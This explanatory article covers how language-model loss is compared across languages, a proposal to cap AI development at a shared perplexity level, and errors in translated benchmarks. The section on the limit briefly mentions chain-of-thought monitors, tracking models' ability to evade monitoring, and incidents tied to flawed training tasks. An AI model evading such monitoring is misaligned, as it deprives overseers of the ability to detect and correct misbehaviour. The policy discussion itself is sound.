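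Bits per character has a milder version of the same fault. Cotterell and colleagues give the example of the Czech word *puč* and its German equivalent *Putsch*. If a model needed 12 bits for each word, Czech would take 4 bits per character and German only 2, because German spells one sound with four letters. The effect appeared in their own results from separate models for 21 languages, trained and tested on translated European Parliament proceedings. French needed about 0.78 bits per character and English 0.85, so French looked easier. In bits per English character, French needed 0.92 and English still needed 0.85.

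Information parity avoids the problems of length, but the score also depends on how good the model is at English. Suppose a model needs 100 bits for an English text and 125 for the Korean version, for a parity of 0.80. After further training on Korean, it loses some of its English and needs 120 bits for each. Parity has risen to 1.00, although the number of bits needed for the Korean text has fallen by only 4%. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025), a study of adapting models to new languages, deals with this by taking the English figure from a separate English model. If that model needed 100 bits, parity would rise only to 0.83.

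The same weakness matters when people compare models from different countries. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (2025) uses information parity to compare Chinese and Western models on translated sentences. It reasonably takes English as the reference because all the models are good at it, but a model that is mediocre in both English and Korean can get the same parity as one that is excellent in both. Parity therefore measures how evenly a model handles its languages. Comparing two models' NLLs on the same Korean text is a better way to tell which is better at Korean.

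### Are some languages harder to predict?

Cotterell and colleagues wanted a fair unit because they suspected that some languages really are harder for language models. In their data, languages with more grammatical word endings tended to need more bits per English character (correlation 0.59). When they replaced every word with its dictionary form, the correlation disappeared. They concluded that word endings caused most of the difference, but left open whether the endings carry extra information or the models were bad at predicting them.

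A year later, *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues, 2019) repeated the work with 69 languages, better models and a large collection of Bibles, and could not reproduce the result. Finnish, one of the languages with the most word endings, was much easier for the better models. Two simpler properties did correlate with difficulty, as models that read single characters did worse on languages with longer texts, and models that read word pieces did worse on languages with more distinct words. One possible reason is that a Bible is too short for a model to learn a large vocabulary, in which case the difficulty would again be due to limited data.

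Their method is useful because it separates the difficulty of a sentence from the difficulty of a language:

NLL of sentence i in language j = n(i) × e^d(j) × noise

Here n(i) is the amount of content in sentence i, which is the same for all its translations, and d(j) is the difficulty of language j. If d is 0.05 higher in one language than in another, the same content takes about 5% more bits. German and Hungarian came out hardest and English and Lithuanian easiest, though the ranking changed considerably depending on whether the models processed characters or word pieces.

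A language that looks hard in one study can look ordinary in another that uses better models or more text. The same doubt applies to Arnett and Bergen's comparison of agglutinative and fusional languages, which *Apples to Apples?* lists among the studies that used an unsuitable measure, perplexity. Dividing by tokens may have hidden some of the gap, because the agglutinative texts took slightly more tokens, which tends to lower perplexity.

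### What parallel text has to hold constant

Bits per English character, information parity and the undivided NLL all depend on parallel text and on three assumptions about it. The first is that a sentence and its translation mean the same thing. The second is that sentences with the same meaning contain the same amount of information, meaning that an ideal model would assign them the same number of bits. The third is that the translations into each language are comparable in style, so that one language doesn't get plainer sentences than another.

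Translations often differ slightly in meaning. The Chinese cat sentence does not mark tense, so it could also mean "The cat is sitting on the mat". An English writer has to choose a tense, and a model needs bits to predict that choice. Mielke and colleagues make the same point about other features of grammar, and note that translators sometimes add or omit information to help their readers.

Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026), in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, mainly dispute the assumption about information. A model's NLL measures how surprising the wording is, and one wording of a thought can be much more surprising than another. An earlier paper by Poelman and colleagues illustrated this with invented numbers. In its example, a Spanish model has a perplexity of 20 on "Sabe jugar al ajedrez", while an English model has 22 on "Do you know how to play chess" and 18 on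 "Can you play chess". Whether the Spanish model looks better depends on which English sentence the translator wrote.

To see whether this happens in practice, Poelman and de Lhoneux used about 2,000 English news sentences that each had four German versions. Two were independent translations, and the other two reworded those translations as much as possible while keeping the meaning. They trained small models on European Parliament text, one for English, one for German and one for all 21 languages. For each sentence, they checked whether the four German versions all scored better than the English or all scored worse.

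With the separate models, the choice of German version changed which language scored better on a sentence 47% of the time for NLL per token and 50% of the time for bits per character. For the multilingual model, the figures were 51% and 52%. A single sentence is therefore almost useless for deciding which of two languages a model handles better.

Averages over the whole set were more stable. NLL per token was 6.91 nats for English and between 6.43 and 6.64 for the four German versions, so German looked easier whichever version they used. Poelman and de Lhoneux then put the easiest version of each German sentence into one set and the hardest into another. The easiest set averaged 5.89 and the hardest 7.23, so whether German looks easier or harder than English depends on which set is tested.

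Sorting like this is an extreme case, since no translator would pick the easiest of four wordings 2,000 times in a row by accident. But translators do have consistent habits, and Mielke and colleagues measured how much these affect difficulty. The standard deviation in difficulty was about 5% among 11 German Bibles and also among 11 French ones, compared with about 8% across all 106 Bibles in 62 languages. Modern news text seems to vary less, with a spread of about 1% among four English translations of the same material.

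The researchers also checked whether translated text is easier to predict than text originally written in the same language, as many linguists have thought. At first, the original sentences were about 2.7% harder to predict. But the models had trained mostly on translations, and the difference almost disappeared when the researchers trained them on equal amounts of both. This matters for parallel text, where usually one language is the original and the others are translations. The result suggests that this imbalance is not a serious problem if the training text is balanced, but it rarely is.

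### A comparison of the measures on matched models

*Apples to Apples?* addresses the same problem by building models that ought to be comparable and checking which measures give them similar scores. The researchers trained 50 small models with the GPT-2 architecture, one for each combination of ten languages and five vocabulary sizes from 8,192 to 81,920 tokens. Every language had the same 2.3 million sentences in translation, mostly film and television subtitles. Six larger models covered English, Chinese and Arabic with about twenty times as much text, most of it United Nations documents.

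They scored every model on three sets of parallel text using six measures: perplexity, negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token, bits per character, bits per byte, total NLL per sentence and mean reciprocal rank. Mean reciprocal rank uses only the correct token's position in the model's ranked list of guesses. It gives 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on, averaged over the text.

They argued that a fair measure should not be predictable from the length of the text, but five of the six measures were. The table gives the correlation on FLORES-200 between each measure and the length it is most likely to depend on.

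| Measure | Length | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | tokens | −0.93 |
| NLL per token | tokens | −0.93 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | tokens | 0.89 |
| Bits per byte | bytes | −0.94 |
| Bits per character | characters | −0.81 |
| NLL per sentence | tokens | −0.19 |
| NLL per sentence | bytes | 0.14 |
| NLL per sentence | characters | −0.38 |

Model rankings by perplexity, NLL per token and mean reciprocal rank mostly followed vocabulary size, with the smallest vocabularies on top in every language. Chinese ranked last on bits per byte and bits per character. The larger models showed the same pattern.

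None of the correlations for NLL per sentence was statistically significant, but with only ten languages, a real correlation of −0.38 could easily go undetected. The researchers reply that the same ten languages were enough to detect the other biases, but those correlations were all above 0.8. It is safer to say that undivided NLL depends on length much less than the other measures do.

In a second experiment, they tested English against two independent German translations of the same news text. Like Poelman and de Lhoneux, they also made one set from the easier translation of each sentence and another from the harder one. English was easier than all four German sets by NLL per sentence, but harder than all four by bits per byte and bits per character. With measures that depend on tokens, the ranking changed with the translation, especially at vocabularies of about 33,000 or more. When they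 repeated the test with random samples, the rankings were unstable up to 100 sentences and settled at around 500.

The third experiment used nine existing multilingual models. BLOOM was the most informative because its developers published its training mixture, which was 31.3% English, 18.3% Chinese, less than 1% Arabic and no Russian. BLOOM scored best on Russian by perplexity, and worst on Chinese by bits per byte and bits per character. Only NLL per sentence put the four languages in the order of their training shares. The researchers assumed that more training text means better prediction, which may not hold for two languages with similar shares. Still, no sensible measure should rank first a language that BLOOM never trained on.

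Rankings by NLL per sentence varied more between test sets than rankings by the other measures, which seems like a disadvantage. The researchers see it as a strength, because they think the other measures look stable only because the length of a script hardly changes between texts. They are probably right, but the variation also means that a ranking based on one test set may not hold for another.

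### How far the two studies disagree

*Apples to Apples?* recommends comparing the NLL of parallel sentences, while Poelman and de Lhoneux warn that parallel meaning is not enough to make the comparison fair. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, mainly because they use "NLL" for different quantities. In Poelman and de Lhoneux's paraphrase test, it is an average per token, which *Apples to Apples?* also found unreliable. The test did not include the undivided NLL.

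The undivided NLL can be roughly estimated from their published figures. English averaged 2.27 bits per character and the four German versions between 2.09 and 2.20, so German again looked easier. But in the data of Cotterell and colleagues, the German text was about 16% longer than the English. If that also holds for these news sentences, the German versions would average 2.42 to 2.55 bits per English character, and English would be easier, as *Apples to Apples?* found. The same calculation for the sorted set with the easiest wordings gives about 2.11, still below the 2.27 for English. So the undivided NLL would probably pass with ordinary translations and fail with the sorted set.

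*Apples to Apples?* leaves out the two reworded German versions and concedes that including them could put German ahead of English. It argues that rewordings aren't equivalent, since "Can you play chess?" might be about whether someone has a board or is free to play, while "Do you know how to play chess?" is not. That is a fair distinction, but translators choose between the same two questions whenever they translate the Spanish one, so ordinary translations can differ in the same way, though usually by less.

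The remaining disagreement is about how small a difference one can trust. Using more sentences averages out random differences in wording, and 500 seems to be enough, but it does not remove a translator's consistent habits, which affect every sentence in the same direction. If German translations of the Bible can differ by 5%, a 3% gap between German and English on one set of translations is not good evidence that a model is worse at German. GPT-2 needed two and a half times as many bits for Russian as for English, a gap far too large for any translator to have caused.

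## Perplexity as a shared measure for limiting AI development

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI developers to slow down together. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* that nobody had said how to measure their speed. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the first post in which OpenAI published its own measurements. A shared limit would hold every developer to the same number, whatever languages its corpus contains.

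### What OpenAI published

OpenAI runs each base model on a fixed set of the company's internal source code and records the log-perplexity, which is the cross-entropy, or loss, from the previous section. The calculation uses natural logarithms, so the unit is nats per token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI saw at this level |
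|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | below 0.8 | below 2.2 | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |

字母榜's *困惑度，为什么成了衡量RSI进度的“度量衡”？* (2026) gives the perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1. The whole table covers a fall of 23%. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

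### The proposed limit

Developers would agree on a level of loss, alongside other measurements, and not go below it until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would then agree on the next limit. Pachocki's example of a milestone that would allow this is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*, notes that Pachocki did not choose a threshold or say who would check compliance.

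Pachocki prefers perplexity to benchmarks because models soon solve nearly everything in a benchmark, while perplexity has stayed informative since GPT-3.5. Soon after OpenAI switched to the model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single chat thread. Pachocki also worries that something similar could happen in AI research from 2027, faster than safety methods could adapt.

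He concedes four difficulties. Developers measure loss on different data, so their figures are not directly comparable. One can't tell from a model's loss which tasks it can do. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their loss. And nobody knows the floor, the loss that a perfect predictor would reach. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, the step from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove a fifth of the avoidable loss, while the equal step from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half.

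For a common limit to work, three things have to be true:

- A model with a lower loss is more capable.
- Losses from different developers are comparable.
- One reference text is fair to all of them.

### Does a lower loss mean a more capable model?

In OpenAI's series of models, large falls in loss came with new abilities. But this is one company's record, and OpenAI matched the abilities to the loss levels afterwards. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Without such predictions, it is hard to know where to set a limit.

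A model can also have a lower loss than another while giving fewer right answers. Suppose two models answer four yes-or-no questions. One puts 95% on each answer it chooses and gets three right, while the other puts 60% on each and gets two right. The first model's average loss is 0.79 nats per question and the second's is 0.71, because the first model's one confident mistake adds so much to its loss. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, shows that a more confident model has a lower perplexity only if its accuracy is also sufficiently higher.

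The bigger gap is in what happens after pretraining. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a developer rewards a model for solving problems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists the figures Kaplan used, which include scores on AECI, Anthropic's own index of overall capability:

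| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3, work through a problem at length before answering. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show a similar but smaller mismatch between loss and score. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

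The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. But capability was rising faster than before during much of that period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index, the ECI, grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the speed-up starting in about April 2024.

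Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast models would still improve under a limit on loss. The study predicted the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from each model's release date and the loss of its base model, which together explained 90% of the variation. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. A cap on loss would therefore cut the speed of progress roughly in half (the 95% interval for what remains runs from 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models. The estimate may also overstate the effect of a cap, since developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving models.

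A lower loss usually means a more capable model, but models with the same loss can differ in capability, so a limit on loss would not reliably limit capability.

### Comparing losses between developers

Suppose two models each give a million-byte reference text a total negative log-likelihood of 190,000 nats, so they predict it equally well. If one model's tokenizer splits the text into 250,000 tokens and the other's into 300,000, their losses are 0.76 and 0.63 nats per token. A rule that halted development once loss fell below 0.70 would stop only the second developer.

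Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, sees this as a problem between OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word, so Anthropic would look closer to any fixed limit than it is. Several OpenAI employees answered that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They are right that it is easy. If all developers measured the same text, dividing by its bytes would remove most of the problem, although some vocabularies could keep a small advantage. Davidmanheim objects that developers disadvantaged by a rule shouldn't have to explain why it needs adjusting.

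The tokenizer may have distorted OpenAI's own curve too. The company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published figures do not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the code into fewer tokens, loss per token would have risen and hidden some of the progress.

A harder problem is that developers measure loss on different texts. Kaplan published a loss curve that runs from Claude 1 to Anthropic's latest internal models, but Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only its shape can be compared with OpenAI's. Developers could perhaps agree on a percentage limit, such as no more than a 10% fall from today's loss. The limit would not depend on the units, since a 10% fall in nats per token is also a 10% fall in bits per byte if the tokenizer stays the same. But equal percentage falls on different texts would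 still not be equivalent, because each text has its own unknown minimum loss.

### A reference text for a developer that trains mostly on Chinese

Nobody outside the companies knows whether any frontier developer trains mainly on Chinese, so this example is hypothetical. Two models are equally capable, but one was trained mostly on English and the other mostly on Chinese. The reference text is an English document with a Chinese translation. Scores on both versions are in bits per character of the English text, so that the two count as the same amount of content, and the limit is 0.50.

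| Reference text | Model trained mostly on English | Model trained mostly on Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| English original | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Chinese translation | 0.58 | 0.49 |

If the reference text is in English, the English-trained model is over the limit and the Chinese-trained model is well under it. If the text is in Chinese, the reverse is true. The fairest rule is probably to judge each model by its better language, since a dangerous ability is just as dangerous in Chinese as in English. Both models would then be over the limit.

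But this rule works only if the two versions are equally hard to predict. If the translator's style made the Chinese version 5% harder to predict, 0.49 would become 0.51 and the Chinese-trained model would pass. The German Bibles that Mielke and colleagues compared differed by about that much, though translations of modern news varied less. The differences in loss that matter for a limit are not much larger. GPT-4.5's loss was 3% below GPT-4o's, and the drop from 0.76 to 0.70, the top of Pachocki's window, is 8%. A carefully translated set of news texts might be good enough, but a single translator's version of one book would not be.

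### Does source code solve the problem?

OpenAI's choice of source code seems to avoid these problems. Programmers in Beijing and San Francisco use the same programming languages, and recent tokenizers from different countries split code into tokens of nearly the same average length. A developer that trained mainly on Chinese prose could still have trained on as much code as anyone else.

Loss on code depends on how much code is in the training corpus, and developers use different mixtures. Raschka expects some future pretraining gains to come from working out how much code to include. A developer could therefore cross the limit by adding code, with little change in its model's other knowledge. The philosopher Toby Ord raised a related objection to OpenAI's curve, that newer models train with more focus on code. The comments and variable names in OpenAI's code are also presumably in English.

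Ivanov's data suggest that the choice of text matters less than this implies. The study measured loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and the choice of mix barely changed the result. Losses on individual datasets correlated less strongly, though, and a limit based on one company's code would rely on a single dataset. Ivanov doesn't give the languages of the texts, so we can't tell from the study whether losses on Chinese prose would correlate with the others.

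Code is still probably the best single reference text if the limit is meant to control hacking and automated AI research, since both consist largely of programming. It is worse for other dangers, because a model that learned more biology from Chinese text might show almost no improvement on code, and its perplexity on code would then not reveal what it had learned.

OpenAI can hardly share its internal code with competitors, so a neutral body would have to collect unpublished code and measure the perplexity of every developer's base model on it.

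### Getting around the limit

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse without making their models weaker. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), he thinks changes to training could do this at almost no cost. Ivanov gives the absurd example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z but could still be extremely capable.

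Developers normally want good scores, but a limit based on perplexity would give them a reason to score badly. A developer could leave most English out of its corpus, score badly on an English reference text and explain that it serves Chinese customers. An inspector who couldn't see the corpus would not be able to tell whether this was true. Davidmanheim thinks that loss is harder to game than most other measures, but agrees that a developer could easily sabotage its score on a particular dataset, which is a good reason to keep the reference text secret.

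Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers into more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated tasks and has evidence that flawed tasks contributed to recent incidents. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures would cover much of what loss misses, but measuring overall capability requires running benchmarks, and someone has to choose which language to test in.

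### Would Chinese developers take part?

No Chinese developer seems to have responded publicly by early December 2026, although Chinese news outlets covered both posts. 苏 (2026), in *OpenAI又想叫暂停*, reports suspicions that OpenAI wants common limits to gain time. A percentage limit would give Chinese developers a further reason to refuse, because if they start with a higher loss and everyone may reduce it by the same 10%, they stay behind.

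Compliance would be easier to check for developers that publish their models' weights. Anyone with enough computing power can measure the loss of a published base model on any text in any language, as Ivanov did, though DeepSeek V4 Pro was too big for the machine. For OpenAI and Anthropic, outsiders have only the companies' own figures. But outsiders can check published weights only after release, so they would find a violation only after it had happened.

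## Translated benchmarks and the errors translation adds

The usual way to test models in many languages is to translate an English benchmark, as OpenAI did with MMMLU. This costs much less than writing a new test for each language, and every language gets the same questions. But a mistranslated question may have a different correct answer, or none, and models then lose points for reasons unrelated to their ability. Some translations also make a question easier.

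### What can happen to one question

Here is an invented question:

Which of these animals is a rodent, weighs more than half a pound as an adult and does not hibernate?
A. Mouse. B. Rat. C. Groundhog. D. Rabbit.

The answer is B. Mice are too light, groundhogs hibernate and rabbits are not rodents. The table lists five ways a Chinese translation could change the question.

| Fault | Chinese version | Effect |
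|---|---|---|
| Wrong term | "Small mammal" for "rodent" | Rabbit is now right too, but the answer key accepts only B |
| Identical options | 老鼠 for both mouse and rat | A and B look the same, so even a model that knows the answer has to guess |
| Lost negation | "Hibernates" for "does not hibernate" | C is now right, and the key still has B |
| Changed unit | Half a kilogram for half a pound | Rats weigh about 300 grams, so no option is right |
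| New clue | 小鼠 for mouse and 大鼠 for rat | The names mean roughly "little mouse" and "big mouse", which gives away the heavier animal |

The last row is a correct translation. 小鼠 and 大鼠 are the proper zoological names, and a careful translator might choose them to avoid the identical options. Translation can also remove clues. An English reader may remember from Groundhog Day that the groundhog spends the winter underground, but the zoological name 旱獭 would remove that hint.

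Real benchmarks contain all these types of fault. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) lists examples from machine translations into European languages. In a Slovenian MMLU question, the options "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" were translated identically. A Romanian maths problem replaced pounds with kilograms but kept the prices. A Danish one changed 2 miles to 3 kilometres, which alters the calculation.

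Human translators make such mistakes too. MGSM is a set of 250 school maths problems that professionals translated into ten languages. One of its German questions asks how many girls are in the girl scouts, while the English original asks how many are not. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) reports this and several similar errors.

Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026), in *Recovered in Translation*, trace many errors to translating a question separately from its answer options. In Ukrainian versions of MMLU, the option "Only I", where I is a Roman numeral, became "only me". They also found that translation gave away an answer in Winogrande, a test in which the model must choose which of two nouns fills a blank. In one sentence, people feared that wine would ruin a bed and a blanket, but one of the two was not ruined. The Ukrainian verb has a neuter ending, and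 only "bed" is neuter, so a model can answer from grammar alone.

### Three causes of a lower score

Suppose a model scores 90% on an English test and 80% on its Chinese translation. The gap may come from faults in the English original, errors the translator added, or the model being worse in Chinese.

Errors in the original English questions are fairly common. Peter and colleagues changed 22 of the 250 English questions in MGSM because they were wrong or ambiguous. In one, Adrien earns $40,000, which is 30% more than Lylah, and both salaries then rise by 40%. Their new total should be about $99,077, but the answer key has $95,200, which is right only if Lylah earned 30% less than Adrien. An error like this lowers the English score too, so it usually doesn't widen the gap between languages, but it could if the model had memorized the English question with its official answer.

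Translators may also keep or correct errors in the English original. One science question has "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets", and the German version repeats the error, so someone who checked only the German would blame the translator.

Translation errors are easy to mistake for weaknesses of the model. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, used an AI grader to classify the mistakes of twelve models on maths problems in eleven languages. The grader often reported that a model had noticed a key detail and then dropped it. In one small set of problems, it reported this 4.18 times as often as native speakers who checked a sample of the answers, compared with 1.17 times elsewhere. Beesetty found that the Chinese and Bengali translations in that set had lost a clause that the official answer depended on, so the models were solving a different problem.

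An evaluator can often find out why a model fails a translated item by giving it three versions: the English, the translation and a corrected translation. If the model fails the English, the translation may not be the cause. If it solves the English and the corrected translation but fails the first translation, the translation is the likely cause. If it solves only the English, and the corrected translation is good, the model is probably weaker in the other language. Because models also make random mistakes, the pattern over hundreds of items is more informative than the result on any one item.

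### How common the errors are

EU20 is a suite of five English benchmarks machine-translated into 20 European languages with DeepL. The benchmarks are MMLU, ARC (school science), GSM8K (school maths), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene). Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) audited the whole suite in *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*.

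The answer key matched the English in every language, but 327 of the 10,042 HellaSwag test items had empty answer options in at least one language. The worked examples in HellaSwag prompts also came from the test set, so a model might occasionally see the answer to the question it was about to get, though the effect was at most 0.08 points. In ARC, the worked examples mixed easy and hard questions in every language except English, which makes the comparison with English slightly unfair.

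They then had three language models mark translation errors, and counted an error only when at least two of them agreed.

| Benchmark | Items without an agreed error | Share of meaning errors rated major |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 72.6% | 73.9% |
| MMLU | 66.3% | 81.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.2% | 75.4% |
| GSM8K | 56.7% | 83.4% |
| HellaSwag | 19.3% | 87.6% |

Translation quality depended more on the benchmark than on the language. HellaSwag scored poorly in every language, probably because its options are sentence fragments and its texts are long. Longer texts got lower quality scores in all five benchmarks.

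The true error rates are probably higher than the audit found. It used GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Large, which all agreed poorly with professional translators in the separate study with the Slovenian and Danish examples. On the same 225 items, the professionals marked about six errors per item, while the models marked between 1.3 and 2.7. Many of the extra errors may be matters of style that don't affect the answer.

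The researchers released a cleaned version of EU20. The cleaning filled in missing text and fixed structural faults, but left ordinary mistranslations in place.

### How many points the errors cost

Models can often guess what a bad translation meant, so counting translation errors does not measure how much they lower scores. In MGSM, one German question has Thursday where the English has Tuesday, and most models solved it anyway.

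Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues used part of EU20 to estimate how translation errors affect benchmark results. They had four language models mark errors in 651 translated items from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K. One of the four, GPT-5.2, also marked faults in the English originals. Its error marks matched those of professional translators most closely, with an F1 score of 0.55, where 1 would mean that it marked exactly the same errors. Eight open-weight models then answered the items in English and in translation, which gave 4,993 pairs of answers.

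The researchers fitted this logistic regression:

probability of a correct answer = σ(a × T + b × S + c × E + adjustments)

T is 1 if the translation contains an error, S is 1 if the English original contains a fault, and E is 1 if the same model solved the English version. Each is 0 otherwise. The adjustments allow for the language, the benchmark and the model, and the function σ turns the sum into a probability. The estimate for T therefore compares items with and without translation errors that are alike in the other respects.

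| | All items | Items the model solved in English |
|---|---|---|
| Translation error | −5.6 to −7.5 points | −6.1 to −10.7 points |
| Fault in the English original | −3.5 to −3.7 points | −4.2 to −4.7 points |

The ranges come from using each of the four annotators in turn. The drop for translation errors was statistically significant with all four, but the drop for faults in the English was not significant with most of them. A fifth annotator, the specialized translation-scoring program xCOMET, gave a smaller drop of 4.6 points over all items, with an interval that just reached zero.

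GPT-5.2 found an error in the translation for 63% of the answers. Multiplying this share by the estimated loss of 6.76 points when there is an error gives an overall loss of about 4.3 points. The eight models got 73.0% right in English and 58.9% in translation, so translation errors would account for about 30% of the 14-point gap. Most of the rest presumably comes from the models' real weakness in the other languages and from translation errors that GPT-5.2 missed.

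This estimate could be too high or too low. Long and complicated questions are harder to translate and probably also harder to follow in a language the model knows less well, so some of the drop may be due to difficulty rather than translation errors. But the regression treats a clumsy phrase and a lost negation alike, and annotators miss errors, both of which would tend to make the estimate too low. The automatic annotators also agreed little more than chance would predict on which items contained errors, though they all led to similar estimates, which is somewhat reassuring.

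Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues also used the regression to predict how the eight models would score if no translation had errors. The predicted scores were 1 to 4.6 points higher and the ranking hardly changed, so they concluded that translation errors act as a roughly uniform penalty. This conclusion was almost inevitable because the regression uses a single value of a for all eight models, which assumes that an error hurts each of them about equally. It is still unclear whether translation errors hurt Chinese and American models equally. Only one of the eight models, Qwen2.5-32B, was Chinese, and the study did not cover the Chinese language.

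### Translations that raise scores

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 "decision models", which are language models adapted to give a probability for each answer option. The models answered the same items in English, in the benchmark's human translation and in a new translation by a language model. The items came from Belebele, a reading test, and XNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

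| | English | Human translation | Machine translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, average of 13 languages | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| Belebele, Chinese | 98.8% | 97.4% | 97.8% |
| XNLI, average of 10 languages | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |
| XNLI, Chinese | 91.2% | 81.5% | 87.1% |

The models scored higher on the machine translation than on the human translation in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language, and 12 of the differences were statistically significant. On XNLI, the gap between English and Chinese scores was 9.7 points with the human translation and 4.1 with the machine translation. Each combination had only 100 items, and the interval for the difference between the two Chinese translations on XNLI ran from almost zero to nearly 12 points.

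Du and colleagues think that machine translations stay closer to the English wording, which these models handle better. In that case, a machine-translated test would understate a real weakness. But the machine translation may also have avoided mistakes that the human translators made, like those in MGSM, in which case the higher score would be more accurate. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but bilingual readers could help by checking the items that models solved only in the machine-translated version.

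If machine translations suit models, they might especially suit models from the same family as the translator. That would matter for comparisons between countries, since a test translated by a Chinese model could then favour Chinese models. Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 each translated *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a test of how AI agents carry out multi-step tasks, into ten languages. Agents scored 0.4 points higher when the translator was from their own family, after adjusting for one translation being better for all agents. The standard error was 2.9 points, so the comparison could have missed an advantage of about five points.

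### Why no single correction works

If translation shifted every score by the same amount, evaluators could simply subtract it. Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, tested this idea for Chinese. Their "translation tax" is the part of a score that a model owes to traces of the English original, such as sentence structure that follows the English, American cultural references or wording that links a question to its right answer. They write the effect of translation as a sum:

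score on the translated test − score on a naturally worded version = gain from English clues + loss from translation errors

The second term is negative, so the two can cancel. Suppose English clues add 4 points to one model's score and errors cost it 4. Its score looks right. Another model that makes no use of the clues but suffers from the same errors would score 4 points too low, and adding one correction to both scores could not fix this. Nobody can observe the score on the naturally worded version either, so Lin and colleagues tried four indirect methods. They worked with 228 Chinese items from MMMLU and, for the first method, 100 from Belebele as well. (They discuss XCOPA, a test of everyday cause and effect that also began in English, but did not run it.)

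| Method | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | English originals against the Chinese items translated back into English | Originals 2.2 points higher (interval 0.1 to 4.4) |
| Rating | Strength of English traces in 30 items against differences in score | No usable pattern |
| Chinese exam | MMMLU in Chinese against INCLUDE, a set of real Chinese exam questions | GPT-4o +0.2, GLM-4.5 +4.0, DeepSeek −7.8, Qwen-Max −12.5 |
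| Rewriting | The same Chinese items before and after rewriting into more natural Chinese | Rewritten items 2.5 points higher (interval −1.7 to 7.1) |

Back-translation adds errors of its own, so 2.2 points is more like an upper limit. The result was also no longer significant without one model that often failed to give a readable answer. The ratings came from a language model instead of bilingual readers, and all but one of the usable items showed no difference in score.

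Rewriting is the best design because it keeps the content the same. Scores rose by 10.3 points on items with supposedly strong English traces and fell by 1.5 on items with weak ones. If leftover English had been helping the models, removing it should have lowered their scores, so the translated wording seems to have hurt the models on the items with supposedly strong traces. But Lin and colleagues did not measure the traces directly. They put an item in the "strong" group if three models had all solved it in English and at least one had failed it in Chinese. Some of those failures would have been bad luck, and scores on items chosen for failures tend to improve on a second try even if the wording stays the same. The rewriting also damaged a few items, including one where the rewriter dropped the list of statements that the question asked about.

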